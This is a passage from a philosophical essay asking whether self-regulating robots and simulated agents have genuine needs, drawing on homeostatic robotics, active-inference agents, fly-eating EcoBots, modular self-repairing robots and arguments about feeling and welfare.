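The best reply connects needs to regulation more loosely. The anaesthetised patient doesn't control her breathing, but her kidneys still adjust the salt in her blood and her pancreas still adjusts her blood sugar. The mice with no appetite still regulate their temperature. Defenders can say that a system has needs if it actively maintains some of the conditions it depends on, and that it then needs everything this activity requires, including things it doesn't regulate. The robot with the reversed charge sensor would then still need charge, as long as its processor slowed down to avoid overheating.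 An ordinary torch would need nothing, because it maintains none of the conditions it depends on.

Jonas's followers will object that *E. coli* builds more of itself from the sugar it takes in, whereas no part of a robot is made of its stored electricity. Defenders can reply that animals also need oxygen, even though nearly all the oxygen a mouse uses ends up as water rather than tissue. But the mouse uses the resulting energy to maintain its tissues, while the robot's charge doesn't repair anything. The word "depends" therefore covers two different relations in steps 2 and 3. The similarity between the two control loops doesn't show that stopping without charge is enough to make charge a need, so defenders have to argue for that separately.

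The claim that origin and material make no difference is harder to dispute. In 2016, Clyde Hutchison and colleagues reported a bacterium whose 473-gene genome they had designed and chemically synthesized. It would be odd to think this cell needs sugar less than a natural one does. As for material, a person with diabetes who uses an electronic pump needs insulin as much as someone whose pancreas makes it. A critic might reply that an organism made entirely of steel and silicon is different, because those materials don't renew themselves as cells do. That may be so, but then the critic is objecting to the lack of renewal, and the material matters only because it causes that lack.

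### Why several needs might matter more than one

A robot that regulates only its charge is easy to describe as a device that keeps its battery level above a threshold. If it must also avoid overheating, an action that helps with one problem can make the other worse. Neither setpoint alone determines what the robot should do, so something in the robot has to compare the two problems. This makes it more natural to ask how the robot is doing as a whole, a question that hardly arises when it regulates a single variable.

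Roboticists study this as the two-resource problem. Lewis and Cañamero (2016), in *Hedonic quality or reward?*, gave a small humanoid robot called Nao simulated levels of energy and hydration. Red balls counted as food and green balls as drink. Each need had a deficit that rose by 0.1 every quarter of a second, and the robot "died" if either deficit reached 100. If both began at 20, it had three minutes and 20 seconds to find food and drink. The program ranked the needs by the formula

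motivation = deficit + (deficit × α × cue)

The cue is the apparent size of the nearest ball of the right colour, and α sets how strongly the cue affects motivation. Suppose the robot has an energy deficit of 30 and a hydration deficit of 40, and sees only a food ball, close enough that α × cue is 0.5. Its motivation to eat is 45 and its motivation to drink is 40, so it eats even though its hydration deficit is larger. One bite reduces the energy deficit to 20 and the motivation to eat to 30, so drinking then takes priority.

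Lewis and Cañamero used α to model pleasure. In one version, a simulated hormone raised α when the robot's situation improved. In another, the robot released extra hormone whenever it ate or drank, whether or not it was short of anything. They found that even this second kind of pleasure could help the robot stay within its limits.

Two years later, Stovold and colleagues used CogSis, the controller they compared with a fixed threshold, to test a more direct conflict. CogSis simulates a flock of agents moving between two points of attraction, one linked to charge and the other to temperature. As a reading gets worse, its point attracts the flock more strongly, and the flock's position determines what the robot does next. A small associative memory stores which colour of lamp goes with charging and which with heat.

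In the harder task, one red lamp both charged and heated the robot. At each step, charge rose by 0.3 or fell by 0.1, and temperature rose by 1.3 or fell by 0.8. If the rises apply under the lamp and the falls apply away from it, the robot can survive indefinitely only if it spends at least 25 per cent of its time under the lamp, to stay charged, and at most about 38 per cent, to stay cool. Separate thresholds for charge and temperature can conflict, since a robot that is both hot and low on charge should both move away from the lamp and approach it. Over 13 runs of up to 29 minutes each, the robot failed once with CogSis and six times with the thresholds.

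CogSis was the better controller in this small trial, but that doesn't mean the robot running it had a greater need. A mouse that is bad at finding food needs food as much as one that is good at it. The experiment does show that a fairly simple program can settle a conflict between two regulated variables, so such conflicts are a weak reason to think a robot has anything at stake.

### An agent that can starve, die of thirst or suffocate

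The South African neuropsychologist Mark Solms and his collaborators give more weight to competing needs. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated agent that must meet three such needs to survive, and argue that such an agent could feel. They don't name the needs, but companion studies from the same group use hunger, thirst and breathing.

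In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) put their version of the agent on a grid of 36 squares, with food on one square and water on another. Its hunger and thirst levels start at 10 and fall by one each step. Eating restores the hunger level completely, and each drink restores a third of the thirst level. But the agent is under water while it drinks and loses two of its six units of oxygen each step. Three drinks in a row would use up its oxygen, so it has to come out between drinks to breathe. The agent dies if its hunger, thirst or oxygen level runs out.

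The agent can't read these levels directly. It receives noisy signals and works out how probable each level is. It then compares plans up to three steps long by their expected free energy:

G = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how much the observations the agent expects from a plan differ from the ones it prefers. Ambiguity measures how little the agent could learn about its condition from those observations. In this approach, called active inference, the agent favours plans with a low G.

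In the basic version, each signal was correct 65 per cent of the time, and the agent survived for an average of 56 per cent of a 120-step episode. The researchers then let the agent raise the accuracy of the signal for whichever need it judged most urgent to 90 per cent, which lowered the accuracy of the other two to 52.5 per cent. Survival rose to 83 per cent. Making food and water more attractive as the agent became hungrier or thirstier gave 67 per cent on its own, an improvement that could have been due to chance. Both changes together gave 94 per cent. On 72 further layouts, each change helped on average, and the two together helped by more than the sum of their separate effects.

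Solms and colleagues argue that an agent with several needs can't add them together. An animal in a burning building might be at 8 out of 10 for overheating and 8 out of 10 for suffocation. If it tried only to lower the total of 16 out of 20, it could move away from the flames, ignore its lack of air, and suffocate. They conclude that the needs differ in kind, as weight differs from height.

Simply adding up an agent's needs can make a dead agent look better off than a living one. Suppose a need is fatal at 10. An agent with needs of 1 and 10 has a lower total than an agent with two needs of 6, yet only the second is alive. A single number can avoid this mistake if it gives more weight to large deficits. Squaring each need before adding gives 101 for the dead agent and 72 for the living one. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin used a more general version of this formula in 2014 to model how animals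 learn to meet their needs. Solms and colleagues also accept that their agent has to use one number, its expected free energy, to choose between plans. They say what matters is that the calculation keeps the needs separate.

An agent can't freely trade one need against another because each has its own viability limit. Plenty of water doesn't help an agent with no oxygen, and a cool processor doesn't help a robot with a flat battery. But a full tank of petrol doesn't help a car with no oil either. So having separate needs doesn't by itself distinguish the agent from a machine that most people think has nothing at stake.

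### The place-preference test

Animals, including zebrafish, will return to a place where they have received cocaine or morphine, even though these drugs meet no nutritional need. Many scientists take this behaviour as evidence that the animal liked how the drug felt. Respondents to an informal poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu chose it as the most compelling single test of consciousness in non-human agents.

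Solms and colleagues explain how their agent could behave in the same way. Suppose certain signals have reliably accompanied relief of a need, and experimenters then produce those signals in a place that offers no relief. The agent would infer that its condition was improving there and keep going back until its real condition became bad enough to outweigh the misleading signals. They predict this behavior but report no test results. They also do not think that passing the test would settle much, since an unfeeling machine with a faulty sensor could pass too.

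Setting feeling aside, the imagined test gives the minimal-need view some support. The agent would be getting hungrier while it inferred that it was getting better off, so its need would not consist in what it inferred about itself. Here, as with the reversed charge sensor, the controller is wrong about the system's condition. We would expect a genuine need to allow such errors, but they aren't enough to show that the need is genuine, because a car with a broken fuel gauge can also have less petrol than the gauge shows.

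### Whether a simulated death is a death

Solms and colleagues claim that their agent has existential stakes and that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do not. They argue that a chatbot's mistakes don't affect its survival, whereas their agent moves closer to its own end when it wrongly infers that it is meeting its needs.

But the agent's body and world are both simulated, so its death is the end of a program run. Another of the group's studies shows how little a death can involve. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) gave each agent 100 trials on the same grid. A trial ended after 60 steps, or earlier if the agent starved or died of thirst. (Running out of air wasn't fatal in this version.) An agent that spread its attention evenly typically died in about 80 of its trials, and one that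 attended to its most urgent need died in about 59. After each death, the agent began the next trial with what it had learned in the earlier ones.

If each trial involves a new agent that inherits its predecessor's knowledge, then even an agent that survives all 60 steps ceases to exist when the program resets the grid, and finding food only postpones its end by a few steps. If the same agent continues through all 100 trials, its deaths are interruptions, and much milder ones than a dead battery can be for a robot that keeps its only map in dynamic memory.

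Defenders of simulated stakes may answer that some simulations are also real instances of what they simulate. The philosopher John Searle remarked in 1980 that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. But a game of chess on a computer is a real game of chess. If having a need is a matter of how a system's states are organised, a simulated need might be more like the chess game than the storm.

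Even so, the simulated agent, unlike the recharging robot, doesn't run on what it regulates. It regulates numbers called hunger and thirst but runs on the computer's electricity, which it can't detect or affect. If someone unplugged the computer, the agent would stop even if its simulated hunger was satisfied. Solms and colleagues cite the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who allows that robots with physical bodies could have real requirements for energy and for keeping their structure intact. This applies much better to a robot with a battery than to a simulated agent.

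*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) argues that the physical battery matters because its depletion can't be ignored, contradicted or overridden. A language model can ignore a sentence stating that its power is low, and later text or a new instruction can contradict or override that sentence. In 2025, the company Andon Labs put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner. When one of them couldn't dock and its battery was running down, it produced pages of melodramatic text about an existential crisis, but the battery would have run down whatever the model wrote.

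Zare considers the objection that if an internal state matters because of what it does, a sentence should count as much as a voltage, as long as the sentence really controls what the system does. She replies that the variable must limit, from outside the system's own representations, what the system can go on to do. A loop made of text would qualify if it had that property.

By this standard, the agent on the grid seems to qualify too. It can't ignore its oxygen level, because the simulator keeps that level outside the agent's model and ends the trial when it reaches zero. The people running the program could remove that limit, which nobody could do with a real battery, and this is a good reason to base the minimal-need view on physical robots. Zare's argument shows that the robot's limit is real, but a torch's battery has a real limit too. The robot differs from the torch because it meets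 her other requirements, which are that it monitors its charge and responds to it.

### Thermostats, float valves and an old car engine

If a robot has a need because it regulates its charge, then many household devices may have needs too. A room thermostat regulates temperature. The float valve in a toilet cistern regulates the water level, with a float that opens the valve as the level drops and closes it as the cistern fills, but hardly anyone thinks the valve needs water.

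The minimal-need view can exclude the thermostat and the cistern valve, because neither regulates something it runs on. The thermostat still works in a cold room, and the valve still works after someone drains and refills the cistern. This exclusion is principled, because the same condition was needed to explain why a charge controller wired to another robot's battery would not be maintaining its own robot.

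Small changes to the devices bring the difficulty back. Many boilers have a frost thermostat, which fires the boiler when its water nears freezing, because ice could split its pipes. The boiler regulates its own temperature to stay in working order. Float valves also controlled the fuel in most car engines of the 1960s. The engine drove a pump that sent petrol to a small chamber, and a float in the chamber shut off the flow when the level was high enough. The engine ran on the petrol in that chamber, so if the chamber emptied, the engine stopped, and so did the pump that could have refilled it. This engine depended on its fuel supply and acted to maintain it, so by the argument from simple organisms it had a minimal need for petrol.

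On the looser version of the view, which accommodates the anaesthetised patient, even some torches have needs. This version holds that something that maintains one of its own conditions needs whatever that activity requires. Some powerful LED torches dim themselves when they get hot, to protect their components. Such a torch would therefore need charge, but a torch without this feature would not.

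Defenders could add another condition, but it is hard to find one that excludes the engine and keeps the robot. They might require several regulated variables, but a thermostat in the engine's cooling system also regulated its temperature. They might require the system to weigh one variable against another, as CogSis does. That excludes the engine, but also the simplest recharging robots, which monitor only their charge. Or they might require the system to travel to find its fuel. The robot does, but a barnacle stays cemented to its rock and sweeps food from the passing water, and it seems to need food as much as a crab does.

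The alternative is to accept that the engine has a need too. Dennett described making a thermostat gradually more complex, by giving it more ways to sense and heat the room, and he thought there was no moment at which it would suddenly acquire real representations of the world. Needs could also come in degrees, with the engine near the bottom, the robot slightly above it and the bacterium much higher. This view is consistent, and it fits the claim that the robot's need is very slight, but it makes the conclusion less interesting than it first appeared. People who say that a recharging robot has a genuine need usually mean to contrast it with an ordinary machine, and on this view an old car has one too.

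### The spider in its den

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith raises a different doubt with the example of a funnel-web spider, which might stay safe and healthy in its den but never have any offspring. If an organism's good consists only in keeping its essential variables within their limits, this spider is doing as well as a spider can, yet in another sense its life has failed. Mature male funnel-webs leave their burrows to look for mates and usually die within months, so a male that stayed in its burrow would be better at homeostasis but would fail to reproduce.

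Reproduction is good for the spider, and not only for its genes, on both Taylor's account and the etiological account that Basl and Sandler use. Taylor counted reproduction among the things that an organism's activities tend towards, and on the etiological account it counts because natural selection shaped the spider to reproduce as well as to survive. So on either account, staying within bounds is only part of what is good for the spider.

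A robot that never left its dock, its equivalent of the den, would keep a full battery indefinitely and never risk being stranded. If regulating charge is all that is good for the robot, staying there is the best life it could have, and every trip to work brings danger and no benefit. The agents on Grimbly and colleagues' grid are in much the same position, because their only task is to survive.

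Defenders can fairly reply that they claimed only one simple need. The spider in its den needs food whether or not food is enough for a good spider's life, and the robot could need charge in the same limited way. But food also keeps the spider alive to go out and mate, if it still can, and nobody gave it that end for their own purposes. A charged robot would most obviously do its owner's work, and without that work its charge is useful only for getting more charge.

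## Robots that feed, repair or build themselves

The 60 Wh robot runs on its charge, but unlike a mouse's food, the charge never becomes part of the robot's body. Some people who deny that this robot has needs think a different machine could have them if it digested food, could suffer damage that made it worse at looking after itself, or repaired and built its own body. Engineers have given robots and programs several of these features, though usually one at a time and in a weak form.

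### Three senses of metabolism

In *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1998), the British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden asked whether artificial creatures, including ones that exist only inside computers, could be alive. Her answer depended on which of three meanings of "metabolism" is used.

In the weakest sense, metabolism means depending on energy to exist. A program qualifies, because it ends when somebody unplugs the computer. In a stronger sense, it means having one's own energy supply and using it for one's activities. A creature may collect this energy or start out with it, and it dies when its supply runs out and it can get no more. This sense assumes that the creature already has a body. In the strongest sense, the one biologists normally mean, metabolism also includes using energy and matter to build and repair the body. The creature has to make new molecules, store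 energy in a form it can use later and get rid of waste. Boden thought that this required a complex biochemistry, though in principle it need not be based on carbon.

Boden held that Walter's tortoises budgeted energy but did not build or maintain themselves. The same is true of the 60 Wh robot. A simulated robot with a number called "energy" doesn't even budget energy, because it has no energy store of its own. Boden made this point about Creatures, a 1990s computer game whose furry "norns" had 255 simulated chemicals and a crude model of glucose metabolism, but no actual glucose.

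The torch is harder to classify. It starts with a battery's worth of energy, uses it to shine and then stops, which is nearly all that the middle sense requires. The robot also collects energy and decides when to stop working to do so. Defenders of the minimal-need view can therefore accept Boden's classification and say that needs begin with this kind of budgeting.

Defenders of the control view will say that needs begin only with building and maintaining a body. Boden's paper doesn't establish this, because she was asking what it takes to be alive. To draw that conclusion from her paper, they have to add that only living things have needs, as Jonas believed. But her distinction does show how little of its own upkeep the robot handles. It regulates its charge, and people do the rest. If a motor wears out, a full battery won't help, and the owner has to replace the motor.

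### A diet of flies

About fifty years after Walter's tortoises, another group in Bristol built a series of robots called EcoBots that ran on food. Their power came from microbial fuel cells, in which bacteria break down organic matter and release electrons to an electrode. The electrons can do work as they flow through a circuit to a second electrode, where they react with oxygen.

*EcoBot-II* (Ieropoulos, Melhuish and colleagues) describes a robot that used bacteria from sewage sludge and ran on dead flies, among other things. It weighed 1 kilogram and moved at 30 centimetres an hour, according to *English University Creates Microbial Fuel Cell Robot* (Shepard, 2004), and it had to store electricity until it had enough for its next action. At that speed, it would have taken almost six weeks to cover the 300 metres that the 60 Wh robot covers in ten minutes. *Energetically autonomous robots*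 (Melhuish, Ieropoulos and colleagues) reports that it ran for 12 days, moving towards light, measuring the temperature and sending a radio message about every 14 minutes.

EcoBot-III, completed in 2010, had 48 fuel cells, collected its own food and water, and expelled its waste into a tray. Ieropoulos, Greenman and colleagues report in *EcoBot-III* that it ran for seven days before a mechanical failure required human help. The robot captured about one per cent of the chemical energy in its food, according to Popular Science's *Self-Sustaining Robot Equipped with New Artificial Gut Eats, and Excretes* (2010). At that rate, food containing 60 Wh would run the 60 Wh robot for less than two minutes.

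Ioannis Ieropoulos, one of the builders, told Scientific American that EcoBot-III "performs the task we design it to do". This gives the control view little support, because farmers also breed hens for a task, and the hens' hunger is still their own. A more serious objection to the robot having a stake is that, if anything in the machine needed flies, it may have been the bacteria and not the robot. EcoBot-III got rid of its waste because the waste would otherwise have poisoned the bacteria.

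If an engineer replaces the robot's fuel cells with a charged battery, the robot works without flies, but the bacteria removed from it still starve without food. The robot needed electric current, and it needed flies only because the bacteria that produced the current fed on them.

EcoBot-II's makers described it as a primitive form of artificial symbiosis, and a cow also relies on microbes, which break down the grass in its stomach. The cow itself still needs the grass, because it builds its tissues from what the microbes release and digests many of the microbes too. An EcoBot gets only electricity from its bacteria, and the matter in the flies either becomes more bacteria or ends up as waste.

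One could instead treat the robot and its bacteria as a single system, part of which does metabolise in Boden's strongest sense. Her remarks on artificial limbs suggest how she might have answered. She held that an artificial hand is not strictly alive, however well its owner controls it, because the owner's metabolism neither made it nor maintains it. By that standard, the EcoBot's pumps and wheels are something like an artificial limb for the bacteria, which couldn't repair them when they failed.

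A robot could also eat without bacteria. In 2010 the US military research agency DARPA was funding EATR, a robot meant to get its energy by burning plant matter. A steam locomotive also burns plant matter if its crew feeds it wood. If EATR had a need and the locomotive didn't, the reason would be that EATR found its own fuel, which the 60 Wh robot already does at its dock. Feeding therefore changes little on either view, except that the EcoBots contain bacteria, which have a much better claim to need food than any robot has.

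### Damage that makes regulation harder

A living body can suffer damage in many places, and the damage often makes it harder for the animal to look after itself. In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that were vulnerable in this way, using soft materials that would let a machine register its own condition. As Nerdist reported, they pointed to an electronic skin that other researchers had made from a rubbery material containing droplets of liquid metal. A tear bursts the droplets and changes how well the skin conducts electricity, so the machine can detect the damage.

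Man and Damasio proposed such a robot but did not build one. Three years later, *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) described a program instead, a small neural network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. The digits also affected its learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each example. Digits from 5 to 9 raised the rate and digits from 0 to 4 lowered it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network could accept or refuse the effect of the digit it had just seen. It decided by testing two copies of itself on recent images, one with the changed rate and one without, and choosing the more accurate.

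The researchers then made the task unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that, for example, every image of a 0 counted as a 9. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the self-regulating one. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the fixed-rate network did little better than guessing, while the self-regulating one kept improving. Man and colleagues did not compare the self-regulating network with the standard methods for adjusting learning rates automatically.

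They also criticised earlier "homeostatic" systems for keeping arbitrary numbers within a range without exposing the system to the results of its behaviour. In their network, a bad choice of learning rate makes the network worse at learning, which can lead to more bad choices. They compare it to someone who has to tell coffee from beer while drinking one or the other to stay at the right level of alertness.

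The comparison makes the network seem more like a person than it is. Someone who mistakes beer for coffee expects to wake up but gets drowsy. In Man and colleagues' pseudocode, the effect depends on the label the network predicted, not the digit's true label. If the network misreads a 3 as an 8, it predicts a higher learning rate, and it gets one if it accepts. The test it uses to decide also measures accuracy on the task the researchers set. A defender of the control view can say that the network looks after itself only in the sense of staying accurate at its assigned task.

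Still, the idea behind the network does distinguish between machines. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) defines a system as vulnerable when its internal condition affects its ability to regulate that condition. The 60 Wh robot is hardly vulnerable in this sense, because its sensors and controller work as well at 10 Wh as at 50 Wh, until the charge gets too low and they stop. Walter's tortoise came closer, because a weak battery changed how strongly its valves amplified the signal from the light.

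Yoshida and Man simulated a simple version of this circle. Two agents move around a field, find food, and eat it or pass it to each other. Each agent's energy has a setpoint of 0 and falls by 0.001 at every step. Below −0.7, an agent can't move, so it depends on the other to bring it food. If the other doesn't, the agent's energy reaches −1 after another 300 steps and the run ends. The 60 Wh robot with lithium-ion cells has two similar limits. It stops first, and its battery breaks much later if nobody recharges it.

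A simpler version of their experiment is more revealing about needs. Only one agent, the Possessor, can act. At each step it either eats, which sets its own energy to High, or passes food, which does the same for its Partner. An agent with High energy has a one in ten chance of dropping to Low at each step, and the run ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row. The Possessor learns to reduce its "drive", which is

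D = −ln P

Here P is 0.95 when an agent's energy is High and 0.05 when it is Low, so the drive is about 0.05 when energy is High and about 3.0 when it is Low. The Possessor nearly always ate, even when it could observe that its Partner's energy was Low. It learned to share only when Yoshida and Man added half of the Partner's drive to its own, so that a Partner with Low energy raised the Possessor's drive by about 1.5.

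The selfish Possessor kept its own energy High, but its Partner starved, which ended the Possessor's own run within a few dozen steps. Its drive depended on its energy but not on whether the run would continue. An agent can therefore regulate its energy perfectly and still bring about its own end. The change that made the Possessor share also raises a problem for the minimal-need view. The experimenters added the Partner's shortage to the formula for the Possessor's drive, just as they had included the Possessor's own shortage. If being in the formula were enough for a need, the Possessor would have acquired a need for its Partner to eat. Defenders of the minimal-need view should instead say that a shortage is the agent's own when it weakens that agent, as it does in the field simulation.

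In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) call an agent vulnerable to the extent that changes in its sensors, moving parts or decision rule make it more likely to reach a terminal state, which no action can get it out of. They call an agent mortal if it has to contend with terminal states. They argue that vulnerable and mortal agents would adapt better to new situations and might come to care for others. They ran no experiment to test this and rely on other groups' simulations for evidence, including Yoshida and Man's.

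The 60 Wh robot fits Christov-Moore and colleagues' definition of vulnerability better than one might expect. If a worn wheel bearing raises its power draw from 20 to 25 watts, its 9 Wh reserve takes it about 650 metres instead of 810, so it is more likely to stop short of the dock. It is less clear whether the robot is mortal. Once its battery is empty, it can do nothing to change its situation, which sounds like a terminal state. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that an agent does not recover from such a state through an outside reset, but they also say that a state can be terminal for the agent even if somebody else could restore its parts. On the more generous reading, a robot is mortal even if someone recharges it every time it runs flat.

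They suggest ways to make simulated agents more vulnerable, such as having the sharpness of an agent's senses depend on its energy. An engineer could do this to the 60 Wh robot with a few lines of code that blur its camera when the battery is low. The robot would then be more likely to miss its dock, but the code would be an added device that penalizes low charge, like the explosives in the earlier example, though milder. The worn bearing, by contrast, wears out through the robot's own movement. That gives defenders of the minimal-need view a reason to prefer ordinary wear to artificial handicaps. It won't persuade defenders of the control view, who can point out that cars also wear out through their own movement.

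### Robots made of interchangeable bars

A robot could counteract its own wear by replacing worn parts. In "Robot Metabolism" (2025), Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues argued that robots will be able to grow and repair themselves only if engineers build them from a few simple kinds of module. They demonstrated the idea with motorised bars that lengthen and shorten and connect magnetically at their ends. The bars joined into flat shapes such as triangles, and some of these shapes then folded into three-dimensional robots. One robot, shaped like a pyramid with four triangular faces, picked up an extra bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it more than 66 per cent faster downhill.

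The researchers describe this as robots growing by consuming material from their surroundings and from other robots, though "consuming" here means attaching. The tetrahedron gained a finished bar with its motor already inside, whereas an animal breaks its food down and makes its own tissue from the pieces.

People also steered the robots remotely, so the demonstration shows what such bodies can do, not what the robots would do by themselves. This matters a great deal on the minimal-need view, because when an operator decides that the tetrahedron should pick up another bar, the robot is like Jonas's torpedo with the pilot still aboard. The 60 Wh robot can't grow or repair itself, but it does decide when to return home. Future robots might combine the two abilities, which would make them a harder case for the control view than either of these robots.

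### Schwitzgebel's solar robot

In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a solar-powered robot that moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so without power it falls apart. It checks itself for faults. If it finds one in its left leg, it orders a replacement and scans the part on delivery. It rejects the part if it is incompatible; otherwise, it disconnects the old part and fits the new one. It has three processors, so it can eject a faulty one and run on the others until a new one arrives. A plastic shell separates it from its surroundings, and it detects and replaces cracked pieces.

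Schwitzgebel was answering people, such as Anil Seth, who doubt that AI systems could be conscious because these systems are not autopoietic. He claims that this robot would be minimally autopoietic and that standard engineering could produce it. He doesn't discuss whether it would need anything. But many enactivists trace needs to self-production, so if he is right about the robot, they have a reason to think it could have needs.

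The electromagnets seem to meet Jonas's objection directly, since this robot falls apart when it loses power. But as with the explosives, having to stay charged to stay in one piece isn't enough to give the robot a need. Replacing the magnets with bolts would make the robot sturdier, and it would be strange if that also removed its only stake in anything. The repairs are a better reason to take the robot seriously, because it uses its charge to make them, not only to get more charge.

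One objection is that the robot doesn't make its own parts. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, the Chilean biologists who introduced autopoiesis, defined an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components, which regenerate the network and mark it off as a unit. Schwitzgebel's robot installs factory-made legs and processors. He replies that humans also depend on substances they can't make, including some vitamins and amino acids, and that people sometimes order these online. He adds that the robot could do a little manufacturing by joining three pieces into a leg.

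The comparison with amino acids leaves out what happens to them after a meal. Human cells link them into many thousands of different proteins, including some of the proteins in ribosomes, the structures that do the linking. The cells therefore help make their own production machinery. The robot can use one arm to fit another, but it can't make a motor, and joining three pieces into a leg doesn't bring it any closer to making one.

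A hermit crab is a better comparison. It can't grow a hard covering for its soft abdomen, so it lives in an empty snail shell. As it grows, it inspects new shells, rejects bad ones and moves into a better one, much as the robot does with its deliveries. The crab surely needs its shell, so a creature can need a part it didn't make. But the crab makes nearly everything else in its body, while the robot gets all of its parts ready-made. We also have reasons to think the crab has needs unrelated to shells.

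Maturana and Varela would probably have denied that the robot is autopoietic. Boden reports that they denied it of a self-sustaining set of chemical reactions in a container, because the container's walls, not the reactions, set the boundary. The robot comes closer because it repairs its shell, but it doesn't produce the shell. Schwitzgebel quotes their statement that a machine's organisation specifies only the relations between its components, not what the components are made of. This rules out an objection to plastic and silicon, but not the objection that the robot doesn't produce its shell, because production is one of the relations they require.

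Another objection is that living things renew themselves all the time, while the robot replaces a part only when it breaks. Schwitzgebel sees no reason why occasional replacement shouldn't be enough. In case it isn't, he imagines the robot in an acidic place that constantly eats away its shell, and gives the robot small channels that release lacquer from a refillable bag to restore the coating.

He has the stronger argument. Human bodies don't renew every part either. Adults can't regrow tooth enamel, and some proteins at the centre of the eye's lens last a lifetime. Water constantly seeps into a freshwater amoeba, which has to pump it out or burst, though in saltier water it would hardly have to pump at all. The pumping is still part of the amoeba's self-maintenance, so the acid isn't an artificial threat like the explosives just because the robot would be safe elsewhere. Maturana and Varela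 would still object to any pause, since they held that a living system that stops producing itself has died. Boden, however, thought that a frozen spore whose metabolism had stopped entirely could still be alive, and the revived embryos and tardigrades support her view.

If Schwitzgebel's robot counts as minimally autopoietic, other machines might too. He suggests one could make a case for his desktop computer, which draws power, checks itself for errors, repels viruses and sometimes prompts him to install new hardware. A standard that loose faces the same problem that the old car engine posed for the minimal-need view, since hardly anyone thinks a desktop computer has needs.

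How this robot affects the argument therefore depends on why someone denies that the 60 Wh robot has a need. Bruckner, who accepted the self-servicing car Tessler, would presumably accept this robot too, since it maintains and repairs more of itself. Boden would deny that it metabolises in her strongest sense, because it doesn't synthesise the material of its body. Feinberg would ask whether it was aware of anything. Defenders of the control view who rely on the designer's choice of setpoint have no new argument against this robot. Those who rely on Jonas have to explain why making parts matters so much more than fitting them.

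### Parts that share a fate

Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on manufacturing alone. By "self-concern" he means a system's tendency to bring about states in which it can keep maintaining itself. This tendency doesn't require beliefs, desires or self-awareness. He argues that self-concern in living things has at least three necessary conditions, but doesn't claim they are sufficient.

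One condition is that the system controls the flow of energy between itself and its surroundings and uses that energy to maintain its boundary and produce itself. The 60 Wh robot controls when it takes in energy but doesn't use it for either purpose. Schwitzgebel's robot uses some of its energy to maintain its boundary, and whether it also produces itself is the question discussed above.

Sims also requires the parts of the body that touch the world to carry information about both the world and the body at once. Robots can meet this requirement fairly easily. The current in a wheel motor rises when the robot drives onto a carpet or when the bearing wears out, so a robot that measures the current can learn about both, provided it can tell the two causes apart.

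The remaining condition is that the system has parts within parts that support one another over different timescales and, to some degree, share a common fate. When a mouse starves, its organs fail and their cells die. If the 60 Wh robot is stranded, its owner can put its motors into another robot the next day. The modules of Schwitzgebel's robot could also be reused, because they all still work after it collapses into a heap. A surgeon can transplant a heart too, but only within hours and only into another body that will keep it alive.

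Though slow and inefficient, EcoBot-III came closer to this standard than the more elaborate machines. If it stopped collecting food, its bacteria would eventually starve, and the current that drove its pumps would fail. Its wheels and plastic would survive. An engineer who wanted a robot whose parts survive or fail together would have to build much more of it from things that, like the bacteria, can't be stored without upkeep.

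## Whether anything can be at stake without feeling

A robot that fed, repaired and built itself might still feel nothing, and some philosophers think it would then have nothing at stake. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An outcome is bad for a system only if it can matter to that system.
2. An outcome can matter only to something that feels.
3. The recharging robot feels nothing.
4. Therefore, no outcome is bad for the recharging robot.

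The same reasoning rules out good outcomes. Feinberg held something close to the first two steps, since he thought interests require at least rudimentary awareness. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that kicking a stone isn't against the stone's interests, because a stone can't suffer, whereas a mouse has an interest in not being kicked.

Taylor and Bruckner reject step 1, because they think drought is bad for a plant whether or not anything matters to it. Many enactivists reject step 2 instead. They hold that sugar matters to a bacterium as food because the bacterium lives on it, and not all of them think the bacterium feels anything.

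The argument works only if "matter to" means the same thing throughout. If it means that the system cares about the outcome, step 2 is plausible but step 1 needs a defence. If it means only that the outcome makes things go better or worse for the system, step 1 is trivial, but Taylor denies step 2.

### Needs that nobody feels

Carbon monoxide binds to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, more than 200 times as strongly as oxygen does. Someone who breathes enough of it runs short of oxygen but still breathes out carbon dioxide as usual. The urge to breathe comes mainly from a build-up of carbon dioxide, so the person doesn't feel that they are suffocating. Some victims fall asleep and die without waking.

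Some people are born without the warnings that pain gives. In 2006, James Cox and colleagues traced an inability to feel pain in three families from northern Pakistan to mutations in a single gene. All six people they examined had bitten and injured their lips or tongue as small children, and most had suffered broken bones or bone infections. A broken leg is bad for a child even if they can't feel it, and probably worse in the long run, because they keep walking on it.

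So a person can need something without a matching feeling. Singer and Feinberg could accept this. The child feels other things and will miss being able to run, and the poisoned sleeper loses every experience she would have had. They require that a system be able to feel, but not that it feel each harm as it happens.

A harder case is a patient who will never be conscious again, but whose heart, kidneys and immune system still work. If she catches pneumonia, antibiotics will keep her body alive, yet many people doubt that the drugs do *her* any good. Her body still regulates itself much as it did before, so the loss of any future feeling seems to explain the doubt. This case supports the feeling requirement more strongly than the other cases count against it. Taylor could answer that pneumonia is still bad for the organism, and that people doubt the treatment because they no longer see a reason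 to prolong its life. He could draw on Basl and Sandler's distinction between having a good of one's own and deserving anyone's concern.

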